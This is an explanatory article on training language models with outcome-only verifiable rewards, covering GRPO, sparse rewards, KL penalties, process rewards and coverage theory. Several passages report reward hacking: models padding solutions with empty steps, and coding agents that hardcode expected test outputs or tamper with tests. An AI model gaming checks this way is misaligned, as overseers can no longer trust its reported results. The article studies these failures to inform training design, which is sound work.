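# Outcome-only verifiable rewards as sparse goal rewards in training language models to reason

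## What a sparse goal reward is

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains language models on problems whose answers a computer can check, mostly in mathematics and programming. The model writes an attempt, a program called the verifier passes or fails the final result, and training makes the model more likely to write attempts like the ones that passed. The reward doesn't depend on the intermediate steps, so a twenty-line solution whose only mistake is in the last line gets no reward, the same as gibberish.

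Rewards like this are older than language models. Researchers who train robots and game-playing programs call them sparse rewards and have mostly treated them as an obstacle, because a learner that rarely succeeds has little to learn from. That history explains why a designer would choose such a reward and why its working so well on language models is surprising.

### Reinforcement learning, and a language model as a policy

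In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in an environment and receives numerical rewards that depend on what it does. At each step, the agent observes the current state and picks an action, and the environment moves to a new state. The agent's rule for picking actions is its policy, which is now usually a neural network. One run from a starting state to a stopping point is an episode. Training adjusts the policy to raise the average total reward per episode. The agent gets no worked examples of good behaviour, so it must learn by trial and error which behaviour leads to high reward.

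A language model fits this scheme with little adjustment. Given some text, it assigns a probability of coming next to every token in its vocabulary, where a token is a word or piece of a word. A program draws a token from those probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats. Developers first pretrain the model to predict each next token in a very large body of text. Reinforcement learning starts from the resulting base model.

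In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) describe text generation in reinforcement learning terms. The state is the prompt plus whatever the model has written so far, the action is the next token, and the environment only appends that token. In the set-up that *BV-Blend* (2026) describes, an episode ends when the model emits an end-of-text token or reaches a length limit. Because the environment adds no randomness and the reward arrives only for the whole text, one can also treat a complete response as a single action. The policy is then a probability distribution over responses to a prompt, which is usually a more convenient way to think about RLVR.

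### Pay for arrival and pay for progress

A sparse goal reward pays only when the agent reaches the goal, and pays nothing for getting closer. For an episode of $T$ steps,

$$r_t = 0 \ \text{ for } t < T, \qquad r_T = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the agent has reached the goal} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

A shaped reward also rewards progress along the way. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) shows the difference with a toy puzzle. The agent sees a row of $n$ bits and a target row, and each action flips one bit. Under the sparse reward, it gets −1 at every step until the two rows match. (Using −1 instead of 0 before success also penalises delay, but it gives no more information about which bits to flip.) Under the shaped reward, it gets minus the number of bits that are still wrong, so every correct flip immediately raises the reward.

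An outcome-only reward depends only on the final result of an attempt, but it isn't necessarily sparse, because it can still give partial credit for near misses. For example, in one experiment Clay and colleagues trained models to produce a particular film quotation and scored each finished text by its edit distance from the quotation, the number of single-character changes that separate the two. The standard RLVR reward is both outcome-only and sparse. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) writes it as 1 if the answer matches the reference and 0 if it does not.

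### Why anyone would withhold pay for progress

A shaped reward seems easier to learn from than a sparse one, but writing a good one requires knowing which intermediate states lead to the goal. Andrychowicz and colleagues mention a robot that learned to stack one brick on another only with a cost function of five fairly complicated terms, each needing careful weighting. They add that shaping is no use where nobody knows what acceptable behaviour would look like. Recognising success is often far easier. Anyone can see whether one brick is on the other, and a program can compare a number with an answer key even if its programmer doesn't know how to solve the problem.

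A designer who rewards steps along a guessed route can also end up rewarding the wrong behaviour. *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998) describes the classic case, in which an agent had to learn to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. In the first experiments, the agent was rewarded for riding towards the goal but not penalised for riding away, so it rode in circles, 20 to 50 metres in radius, around its starting point.

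Lecture slides by Klassen (2016), *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, illustrate the mistake with numbers. Suppose each step gives a reward of −1 and reaching the goal gives +100, and the designer adds a bonus of 3 for every step in the right direction. A step forward now nets +2 and a step back nets −1, so going forward and back again nets +1. The agent can repeat this indefinitely, whereas reaching the goal ends the episode. With no time limit, the best policy is therefore never to reach the goal. The learning algorithm is working correctly when it learns to circle, because circling maximizes the reward it was given.

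The same thing happens with language models. In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained a small model on competition mathematics with a reward for correct answers plus a score for every step of the solution. The step scores came from a process reward model, a second neural network that estimates whether each step is sound. The trained model padded its solutions with short steps that added nothing, and late in training some of these were a single word or an emoji. It became less accurate than the same model trained on correct answers alone. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) found a similar problem. When they added up the step scores, the model learned to write preliminary thinking, which scored well, without going on to solve the problem.

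Despite both results, rewarding progress can still work. Gao and colleagues made training stable again by capping the sum of the scores for reasoning steps. Cheng and colleagues scored a solution by its worst step instead of the sum, and matched the accuracy of training on verifiable rewards in about 30% as many training steps.

Clay and colleagues found an even larger advantage for a shaped reward, though on a single problem from the AIME, an American mathematics competition. Their model solved it in 3.9% of samples before training, 10.2% after training with the sparse reward, and 92.2% after training with a reward that also gave credit for intermediate results. But the researchers had picked those intermediate results, five components of the known solution, for that one problem. The experiment shows how much a good shaped reward can help a designer who already knows the solution, so the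 case for the sparse reward rests on problems where the designer doesn't. Preparing milestones for one problem takes an afternoon, but preparing them for a full training run would take far longer. The run described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the paper in which the Chinese company DeepSeek made this style of training widely known, used 32 different questions at every training step for 10,400 steps.

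DeepSeek's researchers also suspected that reasoning patterns defined by humans would limit what the model explored, so they rewarded correct final answers and left the reasoning unconstrained. They did add a reward for putting the reasoning between designated tags, so the total reward did not depend only on the final answer. They avoided neural networks as judges for reasoning tasks because they had seen models exploit them in large training runs. The model's success is consistent with the suspicion about human patterns but does not prove it.

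### The price of paying only at the end

A designer who rewards only success gives up feedback on partial progress. Suppose a lock needs $n$ two-way choices in a row, and only one sequence opens it. An agent that chooses at random opens it with probability $(1/2)^n$, so it needs about $2^n$ attempts on average. Ten choices take about a thousand attempts, twenty take a million, and forty take a trillion. Every attempt before the first success earns zero, so the rewards don't distinguish a failure that was right up to the final choice from any other failure. If the lock clicked after each correct choice, the agent could settle the choices one at a time and would need at most about $2n$ attempts.

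With the sparse reward, a standard deep reinforcement learning algorithm solved the bit-flipping puzzle only up to 13 bits. Andrychowicz and colleagues argue that such algorithms are bound to fail beyond 40 bits because they will never encounter a success. *Kinematic State Abstraction and Provably Efficient Rich-Observation Reinforcement Learning* (2019) uses a harder lock, with ten actions at each of 100 steps. Choosing actions at random finds the best reward with probability $10^{-100}$, and a small, easily collected reward draws the agent away from the path to the best one.

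Agents that explore without using what they have seen need exponentially many attempts. The textbook *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) shows, however, that in theory an agent that tracks the states it has visited and deliberately heads for the poorly explored ones can succeed in a number of attempts that grows only polynomially in the length of the lock and the number of states and actions. This helps greatly when the lock has $n+2$ states, but not much with text, where every distinct string is a separate state and the number of states grows exponentially with length. Anyone can read a half-written proof, but the environment does not label it as on or off the track.

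Researchers have also changed the reward itself. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved that a designer can add rewards for progress without changing which policy is best, provided each added reward equals $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$, the change in a score $\Phi$ assigned to the states, with $\gamma$ the discount on later rewards. A bicycle then loses by riding back what it gained by riding forward, so it gains nothing by circling. Hindsight experience replay, by Andrychowicz and colleagues, keeps the sparse reward but stores a failed episode a second time as a success at whatever it did reach, much as a hockey shot that misses to the right would have scored had the net stood further right.

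With hindsight replay, the bit-flipping agent could solve problems of up to 50 bits instead of 13, and a simulated robot arm learned to push, slide and lift objects, none of which it had learned from the sparse reward alone. Simple shaped rewards failed on all three arm tasks, with or without replay. Both shaping and replay need something that reasoning problems do not readily supply. Ng and colleagues' form of shaping preserves the goal but still needs a score that tracks real progress. Replay needs each failure to count as a success at some other goal worth learning, and it is hard to identify a useful problem that a failed proof solves.

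### Reasoning as a goal to reach

RLVR takes over the sparse goal reward almost unchanged, with text in place of movement.

| Term | Riding a bicycle to a destination | Training a model to reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Start state | The bicycle at its starting point | The problem |
| Action | A steering or balancing movement | The next token |
| Episode | One ride | One complete written solution, also known as a rollout |
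| Goal | The destination | A pass from the verifier |
| Sparse goal reward | 1 on arrival, otherwise 0 | 1 for a pass, otherwise 0 |

DeepSeek sampled only 16 attempts per question, yet its model's average accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Guessing tokens at random would almost never have produced a correct solution. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{500}$ possible texts of only 100 tokens, and DeepSeek allowed its model more than 30,000 tokens per attempt. Many different texts solve the same problem, but they are still a tiny fraction of all possible texts.

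The other puzzle is that the verifier checks a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the designer's goal. A designer who trains a model on mathematics wants it to reason correctly, but the verifier only compares its final answer with a key. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) gives a programming example, in which passing unit tests, small automatic checks of a program's behaviour, stands in for working code. Reward hacking means raising the measured reward in a way that fails the designer's intention. The circling bicycle is an example, and so is a boat in Rogero's survey that speeds round collecting power-ups instead of finishing its race.

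A sparse goal reward avoids this particular problem because it gives no reward for progress. It can still be hacked if meeting the rewarded condition doesn't guarantee the intended result. Reaching the destination is the bicycle's whole task, but a program can pass its tests and still not work. *Soft-SVeRL* comes close to ruling out reward hacking when it calls verifiable rewards "reliable and not directly manipulable by the policy", but Rogero's survey describes coding agents that write a test's expected outputs directly into their programs, and others that tamper with the tests.

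This raises two questions. Why does a search that should take longer than the age of the universe succeed within a few attempts per problem? And is passing the check the same as reaching the goal, and how does training affect a model where the two differ?

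## How one pass-or-fail mark trains a reasoning model

A reward of 0 or 1 doesn't show a model how to solve a problem, so RLVR has the model attempt the same problem several times and compares the attempts that pass with those that fail. Most of the method is repeating this over many thousands of problems.

### One training step

The AIME problem that Clay and colleagues used in their experiment is to count the pairs of integers $(x, y)$, with both $x$ and $y$ between −100 and 100, that satisfy $12x^2 - xy - 6y^2 = 0$. The left side factors into $(4x - 3y)(3x + 2y)$, so the solutions lie on two lines. One line contains 51 of the pairs and the other contains 67. Both include (0, 0), so the answer is 51 + 67 − 1 = 117.

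A training step begins by sampling a group of rollouts, say eight, which differ because the program draws each token at random. The prompt specifies a fixed format for the final answer, such as inside a box, so the verifier can find it with simple rules. Suppose two rollouts end in 117, three end in 118 because they counted (0, 0) twice, two end in 67 because they missed a line, and one reaches the length limit before answering. The two correct rollouts get a 1 and the other six get a 0.

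The verifier depends on the kind of problem. *MAI-Thinking-1*, Microsoft AI's 2026 report on its first in-house reasoning model, describes comparing mathematical answers using SymPy, an algebra program that can recognise when two differently written expressions are equal. A language model judges some answers instead. For competitive programming, the verifier runs the model's code on test cases.

The next job is to turn eight marks into instructions for changing the model. Most current systems use group relative policy optimization (GRPO) or a close variant. GRPO gives each rollout an advantage, which measures how much better it did than the rest of its group. If the group's rewards have mean $\bar r$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, a rollout with reward $r_i$ has the advantage

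$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma}.$$

In the example, the mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} \approx 0.433$. Each passing rollout has an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each failing rollout has an advantage of (0 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ −0.58. The eight advantages sum to zero. If only one rollout had passed, its advantage would have been +2.65, so a rare success is reinforced more strongly than a common one.

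Subtracting the mean also removes any reward that all the rollouts share. The advantages would be the same if failures scored −1 instead of 0. *DeepSeek-R1* added its format reward to the accuracy reward with equal weight, but the format reward cancels once every rollout in a group follows the format.

Finally, the training program adjusts the model's weights to raise

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} \min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_i, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big), \qquad \rho_i = \frac{\pi_\theta(o_i \mid q)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(o_i \mid q)}.$$

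Here $\rho_i$ is the probability that the current policy gives to rollout $o_i$ on question $q$, divided by the probability it had when it was sampled. The objective increases when $\rho_i$ rises for a rollout with a positive advantage or falls for one with a negative advantage, but the clip limits this increase. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, once a passing rollout is 1.2 times as probable as when it was sampled, making it more probable doesn't increase the objective further.

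The limit matters because training usually uses each set of rollouts for several updates. DeepSeek sampled 8,192 rollouts at a time and split them into 16 batches, so the policy had already changed fifteen times before it trained on the last one. Microsoft AI found that the upper limit needed careful tuning, because the policy's choices lost their randomness if it was too low and became too random if it was too high. Its training program therefore adjusts the upper limit after every step to keep the randomness near a target. GRPO depends on that randomness because it compares rollouts with one another, and eight identical rollouts have no differences to compare.

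### Groups without a signal

If all eight rollouts fail or all eight pass, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. The model then learns nothing from the group, and the computing time used to generate it is wasted.

How often this happens depends on the model's success rate $p$ on the problem and the number of rollouts $N$. *F-GRPO* (Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues, 2026) gives the probability that a group contains both passes and failures as $1 - p^N - (1-p)^N$. The table shows this probability for a few cases, along with the average information in a single mark.

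| Success rate on the problem | Information per mark | Mixed groups, 8 rollouts | Mixed groups, 16 rollouts | Mixed groups, 128 rollouts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 0.01 bits | 0.8% | 1.6% | 12% |
| 1% | 0.08 bits | 8% | 15% | 72% |
| 10% | 0.47 bits | 57% | 81% | over 99.9% |
| 50% | 1 bit | 99% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

A problem that the model solves 99% of the time is as unproductive as one that it solves 1% of the time. The useful problems lie in between, and the set of useful problems changes as the model improves.

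Microsoft AI filters training problems by pass rate. It first samples 16 rollouts and drops the problem unless between 5% and 80% of them pass. It then samples the full group of 128 and keeps the problem only if the pass rate is between 10% and 80%. A problem with a 1% success rate will almost never get through, since it would need 13 passes in the full group, where one or two are likely. The run therefore doesn't train on such a problem until the model has improved on other problems, even though a group of 128 would usually contain a success. Plain GRPO gets no signal from problems the model never solves. *Self-Evolution Reasoner* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gets around this by giving the model the correct answer as a hint.

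### How little information a mark carries

A mark with two possible values carries at most one bit, and it carries that much only when passing and failing are equally likely. In general the average is

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

At a success rate of 1%, each pass-or-fail mark provides about 0.08 bits of information on average. Nearly every mark is a 0, which is predictable and so provides little information. A 1 provides about 6.6 bits but occurs only about once in a hundred attempts.

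The pass-or-fail marks from a whole training run carry surprisingly little information. To train its 671-billion-parameter model, DeepSeek scored 512 rollouts at each of 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million in all. Each accuracy mark carries at most one bit, so together they carried at most 5.3 million bits. That is about two thirds of a megabyte, less than many phone photographs.

The marks amount to two thirds of a megabyte, far too little to contain the mathematics that the trained model can do. They don't need to contain it, because they only select among solutions that the model generates, making its outputs more or less common. A worked solution written by a human would instead supply a correct next token at every position, including tokens the model would never have generated.

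### The same credit for every token

GRPO gives every token in a rollout the same advantage. In a passing solution, the decision to factor the equation gets +1.73, and so does a false start that the model later abandoned. In a rollout whose final answer was 118, the correct factoring and the counting error both get −0.58. Shi and colleagues count this as one of the basic limitations of RLVR, since intermediate steps get no direct credit. Microsoft AI also spreads one result evenly over every token the model wrote, even for tasks in which the model uses tools over many steps.

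It works because the errors tend to cancel. Suppose the model factors the equation in half of its attempts, and passes 40% of the time when it factors and 20% when it doesn't. The overall pass rate is 30%, so in a large group a pass has an advantage of about +1.53 and a failure about −0.65. Averaged over many rollouts, the decision to factor gets $0.4 \times 1.53 - 0.6 \times 0.65 \approx +0.22$, and the decision not to factor gets −0.22. Whether a solution opens with "Okay" or "First" presumably has no effect on the answer, so the average push on the opening word is zero, even though in any single rollout it is pushed up or down as hard as everything else.

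Useless habits that appear alongside good ones get no credit on average, because the model chooses its tokens at random. From the same half-written solution it will sometimes factor and sometimes not, so each choice resembles a small randomised trial. Training makes a choice consistently more or less likely only if that choice changes the chance of passing from that point on. In practice the model almost never writes the same half-solution twice, so training relies on similar situations sharing the same weights, which is also how practice on one problem can help with another.

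Pass-or-fail marks give a noisy estimate of how much each decision helped. The random error in an average over $n$ rollouts shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{n}$, so it takes around a hundred factoring attempts before a push of +0.22 stands out clearly from the noise. Most single decisions in a solution of 30,000 tokens matter much less than that one and would need far more attempts. Habits that help across many problems, such as checking one's work, are easier to reinforce because every batch adds evidence for them. This may partly explain why words like "wait", "mistake" and "verify" became five to seven times as frequent during DeepSeek's run.

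An older algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains a second network, the value model, to predict the final reward from a partial solution, so that each token can receive its own credit. DeepSeek's researchers decided against PPO because the value model is usually about as large as the policy, and because a long solution often revises its earlier steps, so a partial solution is a poor predictor of the result.

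They also compared the two algorithms on MATH, a set of competition problems, using a 16-billion-parameter model. At its usual setting, PPO did considerably worse than GRPO. It nearly caught up when they changed one parameter so that tokens got credit from the actual reward, with the value model serving only as a baseline. The comparison covers only one small model and one benchmark, but it suggests that the value model's finer-grained guesses about credit weren't helping.

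### The penalty for moving away from the base model

RLVR objectives often include a penalty for drifting away from a reference policy, usually the model as it stood before reinforcement learning. The penalty is a multiple $\beta$ of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right].$$

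The KL penalty is zero when the current policy and the reference policy are identical, and it grows as the current policy favours responses to which the reference policy assigns low probability. Clay and colleagues include it because it keeps the model's language fluent and makes reward hacking harder, since many ways of exploiting a reward involve text that the original model would rarely write.

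There is a neat formula for the policy that best balances reward against this penalty, which Shi and colleagues give as

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

With a reward of 0 or 1, the ideal policy is the reference model with the probability of every passing response multiplied by $e^{1/\beta}$ and all probabilities then rescaled to add up to one. If the reference model passes 1% of the time, the ideal policy passes about 7% of the time with $\beta = 0.5$ and more than 99% of the time with $\beta = 0.1$. The relative probabilities of any two passing responses stay the same, and a response that had zero probability still has zero.

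DeepSeek set $\beta$ to 0.001, which makes the multiplier $e^{1000}$. GRPO rescales the rewards, so the formula is only a rough guide, but a penalty this weak puts almost no limit on where training could end. DeepSeek also replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps, because the researchers expected the policy to change a lot over thousands of steps. The penalty therefore kept the model close to a recent version of itself but allowed it to move far from the base model. Microsoft AI's published objective has no KL term. "Staying near the base model" therefore describes the textbook method much better than it describes these two runs.

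Because so little constrains the policy, behavior that the verifier doesn't check can drift. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the model from DeepSeek's first run, mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning. Microsoft AI found that foreign words began to appear as solutions grew longer, and that they coincided with instability in training. Both companies added a reward for keeping to one language, though DeepSeek did so only for its later model, DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek found that this reward slightly lowered performance on a coding benchmark, but kept it to make the reasoning readable. Microsoft AI also penalized length during most of its run, more heavily on easy problems than on hard ones. Rewards like these usually include other terms, though the pass-or-fail mark is still the main one.

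### Process rewards and preference models

The two main alternatives to an outcome-only reward are process rewards and preference models. A process reward scores individual steps. A preference model is a network trained on human or machine comparisons of whole responses to predict which response people would like better. Developers widely use preference models for qualities that no program can check, such as helpfulness.

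DeepSeek's researchers tried process rewards and reported three problems. Steps in general reasoning are hard to define. Judging whether a step is correct is also hard, since automatic labels may be poor and human labels don't scale. Finally, the scoring network needs retraining as the policy learns to exploit it, which complicates the rest of training. The researchers did find process rewards good for ranking finished solutions and guiding a search, but they concluded that in large-scale training the benefit didn't justify the extra computation.

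When DeepSeek trained a model against a preference model that scored helpfulness, the reward kept rising while the trained model's performance on Codeforces, a programming competition site, fell. In the final stage of training DeepSeek-R1, the company used preference rewards for only the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because more steps risked reward hacking.

These are practical objections, and better step-scoring networks could weaken them. There is also the theoretical question of whether learning from outcomes is inherently harder. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, proved that when the data cover the relevant behaviour well enough, learning from outcomes needs more data than learning from step rewards by at most a polynomial factor in the number of steps. Under that condition, their result rules out the exponential gap that the lock in the previous section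 suggests.

The lock falls outside the theorem because an agent choosing at random has almost no data on the right sequence. The theorem therefore places the difficulty in the coverage of the data rather than the type of reward. Process rewards can still be useful, since a polynomial factor can be enormous when a solution has thousands of steps.

The same paper also connects outcome and process rewards by showing that a policy's advantage function, which measures how much a step changes the expected final result, can serve as an optimal process reward. In principle, one could estimate it by stopping a solution partway, sampling many continuations and counting how many pass. The outcomes therefore already contain information about each step, but extracting it takes a lot of sampling.

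### From a named method to runs on thousands of chips

Training on checked answers is older than the name RLVR. In an earlier method, STaR, a model attempted problems, and its developers fine-tuned it on the solutions that reached the right answer. STaR uses only the correct solutions, whereas GRPO also makes incorrect ones less likely. The name RLVR comes from *Tülu 3* (2024), a training recipe from the Allen Institute for AI, which applied RLVR as a last stage after the model had learned from example responses and preference comparisons.

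For DeepSeek-R1-Zero (2025), DeepSeek skipped those earlier stages, starting from a base model and using no worked solutions in the training that followed. Accuracy on the hardest level of MATH rose from about 55% to 90%. The AIME score also improved, to 77.9%, and taking the most common answer from 16 attempts raised it to 86.7%. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, the model scored 50.0%, against 36.2% for DeepSeek-V3, a conventionally trained model built on the same base.

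DeepSeek-R1-Zero got worse at some things that the verifier didn't reward. Its score on a test of following instructions fell to 46.6%, from 58.6% for the base model. Training for DeepSeek-R1, the version meant for users, therefore added example conversations, further fine-tuning and preference rewards. This raised the instruction score to 83.3%. The AIME score was only slightly higher, at 79.8%, so nearly all of the mathematical ability had come from the first, simpler procedure.

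The R1-Zero run used 512 graphics chips for about 198 hours, which DeepSeek said cost $202,000, excluding the base model. Microsoft AI's run shows how much larger these efforts had become by 2026. It had more than 5 million science and mathematics problems and another 160,000 in competitive programming. It sampled 128 rollouts per problem, compared with DeepSeek's 16, and trained for thousands of steps, gradually raising the maximum rollout length from about 8,000 tokens to 128,000.

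The largest job used 4,864 chips, 4,096 to generate rollouts and 768 to update the model. This split follows from the sparse reward, because each pass-or-fail mark carries so little information that most of the computing power goes into producing attempts to be marked.

Training sometimes collapsed because small numerical differences built up between the program that generated text and the program that updated the weights. Microsoft AI's engineers recovered by fine-tuning a fresh copy of the model on about a million of its own earlier solutions and continuing from there. They trained separate specialists for science and competitive programming, for software engineering with tools, and for helpfulness and safety, then merged them into one model. The merged model scored 97.0% on the 2025 AIME. The starting model had seen no reasoning traces, so the reasoning specialist had to find its first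 correct solutions by itself.

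## Why a pretrained model finds right answers often enough to learn

A program that picks every token uniformly at random from a vocabulary of 50,000 writes a particular 200-token correct solution to a problem with probability $50{,}000^{-200}$, or about $10^{-940}$. If a base model solves the same problem once in a hundred attempts, a group of 16 rollouts has a $1 - 0.99^{16}$ chance, about 15%, of containing at least one success, and one success is enough for GRPO to learn from.

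The first figure illustrates the size of the space, not how often random text would pass, because many texts count as correct. But even a bare boxed answer takes perhaps five specific tokens, and random choice produces those five at a given place with a probability of about $3 \times 10^{-24}$, which is too low for any training run to rely on.

A pretrained model finds right answers often enough to learn because most of a solution is easy to predict. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) note in *The Coverage Principle* that most tokens are nearly certain given the text before them, and only a few could go several ways. Suppose 190 of the 200 tokens are practically certain and the model gets each of the other ten right 63% of the time. It then solves the problem with probability $0.63^{10}$, or about 1%.

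### What poor coverage costs

The coverage coefficient expresses in one number how far the base model is from the policy that training aims for. It is the largest ratio, over all prompts $x$ and responses $y$, of the target policy's probability to the base model's:

$$C_{\text{cov}} = \sup_{x,\,y} \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

For pass-or-fail rewards this has a simple meaning. By the formula for the ideal policy under a KL penalty of weight $\beta$, if the base model passes a problem with probability $p$, the ratio for each passing response is

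$$\frac{e^{1/\beta}}{1 - p + p\,e^{1/\beta}},$$

which is within a factor of two of the smaller of $1/p$ and $e^{1/\beta}$. With a weak penalty, the coefficient is therefore about $1/p$, the average number of attempts it takes to get a pass. A problem that the model solves 1% of the time has a coefficient of about 100. With a strong penalty the coefficient can't exceed $e^{1/\beta}$, because the target policy itself stays close to the base model and seldom writes very rare responses either.

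*Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi, 2025) examines whether a cleverer learner could do without a good base model, by counting the responses that the learner submits for a reward separately from those it samples from a model.

Good exploration can reduce the number of reward queries a learner needs. A learner that only samples from its current policy needs more queries as the coverage coefficient grows. XPO, an existing algorithm, adds an exploration bonus and needs only about $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ queries regardless of coverage, where $d$ is the number of features that describe a response and $\varepsilon$ is the acceptable shortfall in reward.

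Exploration can't save the sampling, however. Foster and colleagues prove that the number of samples, and so the running time, is at least of the order of

$$\min\left\{C_{\text{cov}},\ \exp(R_{\max}/\beta)\right\},$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible difference in reward. This is roughly the cost of drawing responses from the base model until a good one turns up. The full theorem has a somewhat smaller exponent, needs $d$ to be large, and exempts learners that request rewards for at least an eighth of all possible responses, which for text is out of the question.

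In the proof, the learner must find one good response hidden among a vast number of others. It can sample from the model with any parameters it chooses, but the good response remains improbable unless those parameters point almost exactly towards it. The learner must therefore either search the parameters blindly, which takes time exponential in $d$, or draw about $C_{\text{cov}}$ samples from the base model.

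The result rests on two assumptions. The learner has access to the model only through a sampling oracle, a black box that takes a prompt and a parameter setting and returns one response with its features. The policies are also linear softmax policies, which have the form

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\langle \theta,\, \phi(x,y)\rangle/\beta},$$

with fixed features $\phi$ and adjustable weights $\theta$. This form can describe a language model in which only the last layer learns. Training that also changes the deeper layers falls outside the theorem. So does the help that practice on easy problems gives with hard ones, since the proof uses a single prompt. The bound therefore doesn't prove that RLVR must fail wherever coverage is poor, but it does rule out a general exploration trick that makes coverage unnecessary.

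In RLVR, the bound also applies to the step that takes most of the computing power, which is generating rollouts. Comparing an answer with a key takes almost none. Reducing reward queries matters more when the verifier is slow, as Foster and colleagues point out for formal proof checkers. Their algorithm, SpannerSampling, samples many responses from the base model but requests few rewards. In its first phase, it requests them only for pairs of responses that differ from each other in ways that earlier pairs did not cover well. In its second phase, it draws many responses in each round but requests rewards for only two. The number of responses it samples grows polynomially with the coverage coefficient, so the lower bound is not far from what an algorithm can achieve.

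Other theoretical results also show that the starting point matters, and that ordinary training can worsen coverage that starts out good. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) proves that, in a simplified model of text, the standard on-policy method can make the correct response nearly certain in time that grows linearly with the response's length. But this guarantee holds only with a probability about equal to the base model's initial probability of producing that response. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) constructs a case in which the coverage coefficient starts at 6 or less, but coverage then worsens while the reward rises.

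### Why predicting text produces coverage

The coverage coefficient is a worst case, so a single response that the base model almost never writes can make it enormous. Chen and colleagues use a finer measure, the coverage profile. For a reference distribution $\pi$ and a model $\hat\pi$, it is

$$\text{Cov}_N(\pi \,\|\, \hat\pi) = \mathbb{P}_{x,\; y \sim \pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\hat\pi(y \mid x)} \ge N\right].$$

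This is the share of reference responses to which the model gives at most $1/N$ of the probability they should have. A low value is good, despite the name.

Chen and colleagues prove that the profile closely tracks the success of best-of-$N$ sampling, which draws $N$ responses and keeps the one with the highest reward. If $N$ is a modest multiple of $M$, best-of-$N$ falls short of the reference by little more than $\text{Cov}_M$. Conversely, for any model there is some pass-or-fail reward on which best-of-$N$ falls short by at least half of $\text{Cov}_{2N}$. A GRPO group resembles best-of-$N$ in that the model can learn from it only if at least one response passes. But the theorem concerns sampling, and Chen and colleagues say that the minimal conditions for reinforcement learning remain unclear.

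Developers usually judge pretraining by cross-entropy, which measures how improbable real text is under the model, on average. Cross-entropy equals the KL divergence, which is the mean logarithm of the ratio above, plus a constant that depends only on the data. The coverage profile instead measures how often the ratio is large, which the mean can obscure.

Suppose model A matches the reference on 99% of problems, but on the other 1% it makes every good solution $e^{1000}$ times less likely than the reference does. Its mean log ratio is 10. Model B makes every good solution to every problem $e^8$ (about 3,000) times less likely, so its mean log ratio is 8 and its cross-entropy is better. But with 100 samples per problem, model A does as well as the reference on 99% of problems, while model B has only about a 3% chance of producing even one of the reference's solutions to a given problem.

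Next-token prediction still tends to produce good coverage because of the logarithm in its objective, which is to maximize the total log probability of the training texts. Each text that a model makes $N$ times too improbable lowers its total by $\log N$ compared with the true distribution. The model can offset this loss by making other texts too probable, but only to a limited extent, because the chance that a given model makes a text drawn from the true distribution $K$ times too probable is at most $1/K$. A model that makes many of the training texts far too improbable therefore can't have the highest total.

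The resulting bound on the coverage profile shrinks as the training data grow, and part of it also shrinks as $N$ rises. The bound does not depend explicitly on the length of the texts, whereas the KL divergence can grow in proportion to length. This difference matters for reasoning because solutions run to thousands of tokens.

The theorem assumes that some setting of the model's parameters reproduces the true distribution exactly and that training finds the best fit. Real training uses gradient descent, and Chen and colleagues show that for simple linear models, plain gradient descent can lose coverage as texts get longer, though normalising the gradients repairs this. The more serious condition is that good solutions must appear in the data with reasonable probability, because a model can fit its training text perfectly and still have no coverage of problems that the text never solves.

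Chen and colleagues tested the difference between the two measures on small transformers that learned to find paths through graphs. Each graph had a start node, eight layers of four nodes, and a target node. In six of the layers, only one node led onwards. In each of the other two, one even-numbered node and one odd-numbered node led onwards, so there were four valid paths.

The fine-tuning data showed one path per graph. In 90% of graphs, the path went through the nodes whose parity matched that of the layer number, and in the other 10% it went through those of the opposite parity. The rule for each graph depended on a parity calculation over half of the graph's nodes, which the model couldn't learn.

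Over 50,000 training steps the KL divergence kept falling, but the coverage profile improved only up to a point and then got worse. A checkpoint from the middle of training covered both kinds of graph, while later checkpoints fitted the common rule better and the rare one worse. The two measures predicted best-of-$N$ success about equally well for small $N$, but coverage was the better predictor for large $N$.

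The model can't tell which rule applies. To simplify, suppose it either splits its probability evenly between the two candidate paths or gives 90% to the common one.

| Probability given to the common and rare paths | KL divergence | Success with 1 attempt | Success with 8 attempts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% and 50% | 0.69 | 50% | 99.6% |
| 90% and 10% | 0.33 | 82% | 95.7% |

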